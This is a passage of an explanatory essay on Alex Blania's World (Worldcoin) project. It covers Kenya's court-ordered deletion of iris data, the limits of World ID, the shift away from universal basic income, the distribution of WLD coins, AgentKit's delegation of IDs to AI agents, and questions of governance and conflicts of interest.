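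Civil society groups, including the Katiba Institute and the Law Society of Kenya, took the matter to the High Court, which found in May 2025 that the company had collected the data unlawfully. According to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Worldcoin deletes Kenyans' iris data after High Court ruling* (2026), the court cited the lack of a proper privacy assessment and concern that people had been pressured into consenting. Each person who enrolled had received 25 WLD, worth about 8,000 shillings.

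The problem of consent extends beyond Kenya. Blania told Bankless that more than half of the people who enrol come for the coins. In Seoul, TIME's reporter met a student who had accepted the privacy terms without reading them and said, "I just came for the money." Payment gives people a reason not to ask what they are agreeing to, though some who come for the money may still know.

The court ordered the company to delete the data under the supervision of Kenya's data protection commissioner, who confirmed in January 2026 that it had deleted "all biometric data previously collected from Kenyan citizens" (Kagonye, 2026, *Why Worldcoin has deleted data collected from Kenyans*). The commissioner's wording doesn't make clear whether this included any split pieces. If it did, the company can do the kind of deletion it resists in Europe, at least for a whole country at once, and those Kenyans could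 enrol again as new people. If it didn't, they are in the same position as TIME's reporter.

### Has anyone fooled the Orb?

Before the launch, one of Blania's biggest worries was that the free coins would be a multibillion-dollar reward for anyone who broke the Orb. Two years later he told Bankless that many people had tried but the company had seen no "meaningful breaches". He said a successful attacker could not create unlimited identities, because the company limits how many people each Orb can enrol and looks for odd behaviour, such as a sudden jump in sign-ups. He said the data would soon be public so that outsiders could monitor the Orbs too.

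This is plausible, but it rests on his word. "Meaningful" leaves room for small breaches, and the company can't count fake enrolments it didn't notice. An attacker also doesn't need to fool the Orb. It is easier to pay real people to enrol and hand over their accounts, so that the scans are genuine but someone else uses the accounts. The phone's face check is the main defence against this, and Blania concedes that it is weak on older devices.

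### What a World ID leaves unproved

A World ID verifies that a person holds an account, but not that the person wrote its posts. The holder could still paste in text from a chatbot, and World is building ways for users to lend their World IDs to AI agents. On the a16z Show, Ben Horowitz said it would be nice to know whether a person or an AI had made a video. World ID would not show viewers this, because a YouTuber who posts a hundred AI-made videos a day is human and could get a World ID like anyone else.

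Proof of human could limit a person to one or a few verified accounts. That would help against crowds of fake accounts, but a single verified account could still be as persuasive as the bots in the Zurich experiment on Reddit.

Some of World's newer checks go beyond proving that a user is human, but they make the user less anonymous. Blania wants Tinder users to be able to prove that they are the person in their profile picture. He also described a way to confirm a single action, such as an invitation on Tinder to meet in person. The recipient could ask whether the message is genuine, and the sender would approve it with a face check on their phone. This would confirm the sender's approval, though a chatbot might still have written the message.

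## What does he think people should receive and control when AI does much of the work?

Blania used to present World as a way to pay everyone on earth a basic income. Since 2025 he has talked more about access to AI, an identity and a wallet that work in any country, and a share of the project's own coins. These are easier to provide than an income, but on their own they would do little for someone who had lost a job to AI.

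### How basic income dropped out of the pitch

Altman expected advanced AI to put many people out of work, and thought some redistribution of wealth might be necessary. In 2016, according to TIME, he helped fund a study that gave low-income people in Illinois and Texas $1,000 a month. Nobody could make such payments worldwide, because no financial system reached everyone. Nobody could also stop people from claiming twice, or AI systems from posing as people to claim. A network of verified people with wallets would solve both problems.

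The project would not itself fund a universal basic income (UBI), and its founders were careful not to claim it would. In their letter introducing the project, which Buteau quotes in *Lessons from Alex Blania*, they hoped only to "eventually show a potential path to AI-funded UBI". At OpenAI in late 2023, Blania put UBI last, after identity checks for websites and worldwide votes on how to govern AI. When a policy adviser from the Federal Reserve asked how the technology would lead to a basic income, he replied that a company like OpenAI could decide to share a percentage of its revenue with everyone on the network. "So we are not solving UBI in any way or shape," he said, according to OpenAI's transcript. Brundage asked whether the small amounts of WLD that users were already receiving every couple of weeks would run out unless AI made the economy much more productive, and Blania agreed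 that they would.

If a company had donated $1 billion a year at the time, the 2.3 million people then verified would have received about $435 each a year. Split among 8 billion people, it would be 12.5 cents each. Paying everyone the $1,000 a month from Altman's study would cost $96 trillion a year, most of what the world economy now produces. Blania named no amount, and a much smaller payment would still matter in a poor country, but no single AI company could fund even that for everyone.

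Blania told TIME that by March 2025 he had "made the decision to stop talking" about universal basic income at the company, though he still called it one possible answer. Another, he said, was to give people the latest AI models so they could learn faster. Altman had been moving toward a similar idea, which he called "universal basic compute", but told TIME he still didn't know the right answer.

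Blania probably changed how he presented his views more than the views themselves. In a Buenos Aires Times interview from no later than the end of 2025, he said the world might need something like UBI in the coming decades, but that he knew it was politically controversial. He then suggested giving everyone some access to computing power, which he thought might become "as critical as water". The company had already written in 2023 about "fairly distributing access and some of the created value through UBI", so Blania kept the idea of distributing access but stopped promoting UBI.

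He does not seem to have returned to it in 2026. On the a16z Show that April, an interviewer asked which economic policies AI would make necessary. The machine-made transcript on StationLM doesn't label the speakers, but the long answer appears to be Horowitz's. He said governments had to learn how to send citizens money, and estimated that thieves had taken about $400 billion of America's pandemic relief. Blania agreed with him, but nobody mentioned UBI. Elsewhere in the interview, Blania suggested that people who enrol might get some free use of ChatGPT as a sign-up gift, which is much less than giving them access to AI as a replacement for income.

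Even generous access to AI may not solve unemployment. A person with a powerful model can learn a skill or start a business, but everyone else has the model too, and customers may use it themselves. Access would help most while people still add something that AI can't, but Blania originally worried about what happens when they no longer do.

### WLD for every human

Blania told Bankless in 2025 that "eventually every human will have some amount" of WLD. Looking back on his 2023 appearance on the podcast with Altman, he described the coins mainly as a way to grow. At OpenAI he had called them "ownership in the network". Both descriptions are fair, but they imply different ways of distributing the coins. Paying early users well helps a company grow, but to spread ownership it must keep enough coins for the people who join last.

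In May 2025, all the WLD that will ever exist was worth around $12 billion, according to TIME, though most of it was not yet in circulation. The users' 75% was therefore worth about $9 billion, or a little over $1 for each person alive. New users in the United States were getting about $42. Giving everyone that much would take about $336 billion in coins, so the price would have to rise about 37-fold. It might rise that much if World became the huge financial network its founders want, but the backers and staff would then gain just as much on each coin they hold.

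Blania has also been imprecise about how much of the network's value would go to users. He told the audience at OpenAI that it would be 80%, and told Bankless that the figure had been about 75% from the beginning.

Blania has admitted that more than half of those enrolling come for the reward. He said this was always the plan and expected it to last "probably another year", until about July 2026. This is a problem for the idea of ownership, because people who sell their coins the same day receive a small payment and own nothing afterwards. The reward may still work if it attracts people who then stay for other reasons. But Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (April 2026) reported that World had struggled to persuade everyday internet users to sign up.

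The project also did not yet include "every human" when Blania spoke at OpenAI. He said it had not provided for people whose eye conditions prevent a scan. He said this affected very few people, since most blind people still have a working iris. He planned to let trusted people give a limited number of World IDs to those who needed them. A basic income would have to include these people from the start, though a login system could perhaps leave them out for a while.

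### Citizenship without a state

A Bankless host asked Blania what he hoped people would build on World by the end of the decade. He said he wanted "some version of internet citizenship", an identity and finances that belong to the internet and give billions of people the same tools wherever they come from. He connected this with the cypherpunks, activists who have promoted cryptography since the 1990s as protection against governments and large companies.

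The idea makes most sense where states do a bad job. Blania said at OpenAI that about 45% of the world's people had no digital identity that could serve the purpose. He found that Americans and Germans were more interested in proof of human, while people in Nairobi or Argentina, who had lived with weak currencies, immediately understood the financial side.

Blania has one good example of what an identity check adds to finance. Morpho, a lending service that runs on several blockchains, pays extra interest on World Chain, but only on the first small part of each person's deposit. Without proof of human, a rich depositor could open many accounts and collect the bonus on each. Blania said Morpho had about 30,000 depositors on World Chain and about 3,000 on Base, a rival chain, and that the World Chain depositors were ordinary people with small savings.

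"Citizenship" still overstates what a World ID gives people. Citizens can usually go to court, vote out their rulers and stay in their country even if its government dislikes them. A World ID brings none of these rights. It also doesn't free anyone from their own state's authority, as Kenya showed when it stopped enrolment nine days after the launch.

In 2023 Blania hoped World could let people around the world vote on how to govern AI, and he listed experiments in democracy among the ways his company might work with OpenAI. He later told Bankless that some governments had said privately that they would never let World launch, because it would allow "democratic kind of votes" in their countries. He called these his favourite stories but named no government, so readers can't check them. An authoritarian state might plausibly dislike a way to count opinion that it doesn't control, but it could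 also have shared the concerns about privacy and cryptocurrency that democracies raised.

World ID can show that each voter is a different person, which is enough for a worldwide poll on the rules for an AI model. A national election also requires checking citizenship, age and address, which a plain World ID doesn't prove. Even a worldwide poll could exclude bots and still be unrepresentative, because the 18 million verified people are about 0.2% of humanity and many of them joined for money. People who enrolled for $42 might also sell their votes.

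### Social networks for people and machines

Blania told Bankless that he expected a new kind of social network with "a positive coexistence of AIs and humans", and that it was probably the right time to start one. He said the network would need proof of human so that people could tell humans from AIs, and that it would choose posts using what AI models had learned about each user. He said it was hard to claim that X made anyone a better person, and he hoped that a feed tailored to him would show him things that improved his life.

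He recognised that a system that knows people that well could keep each of them happy in a private feed while they miss what is happening in the world, and then "we actually don't have a public town square anymore". He said designers would have to strike a balance, but didn't say how. Proof of human wouldn't help here, since every user could be a verified person and still get a different picture of the world. A helpful feed would rely on the same knowledge of its users that he fears persuasive bots having. The main difference between the two is who controls the system and what it is built to maximise.

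He expects AI systems to become persons of some kind. On the a16z Show he said the company had long used the term "proof of personhood", until the team realised that "at some point, AIs will have personhood too". People he met at OpenAI had joked that the public would hate him for denying AIs personhood. He switched to "proof of human". He didn't say what an AI with personhood should own or decide, and under World's rules an AI can get neither a World ID nor a grant of WLD.

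Blania described Merge Labs' mission to Sourcery as "bridging artificial and biological intelligence", beginning with research and medical uses. A person whose brain was linked to an AI system would still have one pair of irises and could get one World ID, but it would be much harder to tell whether the person or the machine had thought of a given message.

### Lending a World ID to an AI agent

At OpenAI in 2023, the founder of a company that makes AI agents asked Blania how proof of human would work when an agent orders someone's groceries. Blania said everyone would soon have at least one agent, and World ID would not prevent this. It would limit how many agents each person could deploy, and the person would confirm which agent was acting for them. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether shops or users would have to manage this.

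By April 2026 he was dividing internet users into three groups: humans, agents acting for a human, and agents acting alone. An agent's owner would give it certain rights, such as posting from an Instagram account, and Instagram would decide whether to allow that. The company had already released a tool for this, AgentKit. The Defiant's *World Launches AgentKit to Let AI Agents Carry Proof of Human Backing* explains that the tool works with x402, a payment system for agents from Coinbase and Cloudflare, and lets verified people delegate their World ID to what World calls a "human-backed agent".

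World opened AgentKit to individuals in June 2026. According to Unchained's *World expands AgentKit as it bids to verify the humans*, only people who already hold a World ID can use it, and only with certain agents, including OpenClaw, Claude Code and Codex. Users connect their World ID through a web service called ToolRouter, create a key (a secret string of characters) and use the key to link their agent. A website can then check that the agent is linked to a verified human.

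Suppose a ticket seller allows four tickets per person. Someone could send fifty agents, but if the seller can tell that the same person is behind all of them, that person still gets only four tickets. This is better than blocking all automated visitors, which would also shut out honest customers' agents.

TIME wrote that delegation would let people be accountable for what their AIs do, but this accountability would be limited. World ID hides its holder's name, so a shop cheated by an agent could bar the person behind it from coming back, but could not use the World ID to find or sue them. A thief who copied someone's key might also be able to send out an agent that appeared to have the owner's backing. The owner would then take the blame, unless the website asked for a new face check before anything important.

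Delegation also changes the project's purpose from separating humans from machines to helping some machines get past the barrier. This makes sense for shops, which mainly need to enforce limits per customer. But a forum where people want to talk to people would have to label human-backed agents as machines or keep them out. Blania's three groups allow for that, but he leaves the choice to the platforms. The company's investors have less reason to care about the distinction between people and their agents. In July 2026 the World Foundation raised $52.5 million to bring World ID to organisations, consumers and AI agents, according to PYMNTS's *World Foundation Raises $52 Million as AI Drives Demand for ID Solutions* (2026).

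### Who would be in charge?

The most obvious objection is that Altman leads both a maker of AI agents and a company that sells protection against them. The reporter who wrote TIME's story said in a newsletter that Altman was perhaps the person most responsible for the problem and was now selling the solution. Blania told Sourcery that he and Altman exchange weekly updates and make the major decisions together at both World and Merge Labs. OpenAI was the largest investor in Merge's first funding round.

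Altman became irritated when TIME asked why people should trust him. He accepted that one could call convincing fake humans a downside of AI, but said he wouldn't naturally put it that way. This doesn't answer the objection, which is about his incentives. AgentKit offers a little reassurance, since it supports Anthropic's Claude Code as well as OpenAI's Codex. The conflict of interest would become serious if World gave OpenAI's agents easier terms, or if OpenAI began to require a World ID for its own services. Blania has suggested free ChatGPT use for people who enrol, which would already tie the two companies together.

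The company's main reply is that it will give up control. Altman told TIME it would be bad if "an early crew had a lot of control over the protocol", and said that many people would own and govern the network. Other companies could build competing apps and even competing Orbs. TIME pointed out that he had also made idealistic promises about control of OpenAI, and later changed them. The company's 2023 white paper described community government as perhaps the project's hardest challenge.

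World has not settled whether to allocate votes by person or by coin. Cryptocurrency projects usually give votes in proportion to coins. If World did that, and its backers and staff had received their full 25% of WLD, users would have to claim a third of the WLD set aside for them to have as many votes as the insiders. Altman assumes that most holders will have started selling by then, but that would give their votes to whoever buys the coins. One vote per verified human would avoid this, and World is unusually well placed to offer it.

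In practice the company has been slow to give up control. In late 2023 Blania said that only its own app supported the protocol but that many others would soon. In July 2025 nearly all use still went through World App, and he called changing this a big focus for the year. His case is stronger on ownership of the technology, since a nonprofit foundation holds the intellectual property and he says he doesn't control it. World also announced in April 2026 that it was making its upgraded protocol open-source so that any app could build it in. That October, *Banking on World's 'proof of humanity'* (Nusca, 2026) covered the Zoom product and reported Sada's answer to doubts about trust, which was that "everything is open source and auditable".

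Outsiders can read the code to find out what the system does, but that gives them no say in how it should work. Blania confirmed at OpenAI that the project can cancel a World ID that came from a faulty or corrupt Orb. It needs that power to deal with fraud. But if people one day depend on a World ID for their savings, votes and AI agents, cancelling one would be close to taking away someone's citizenship, and Blania has not said who would hear an appeal.
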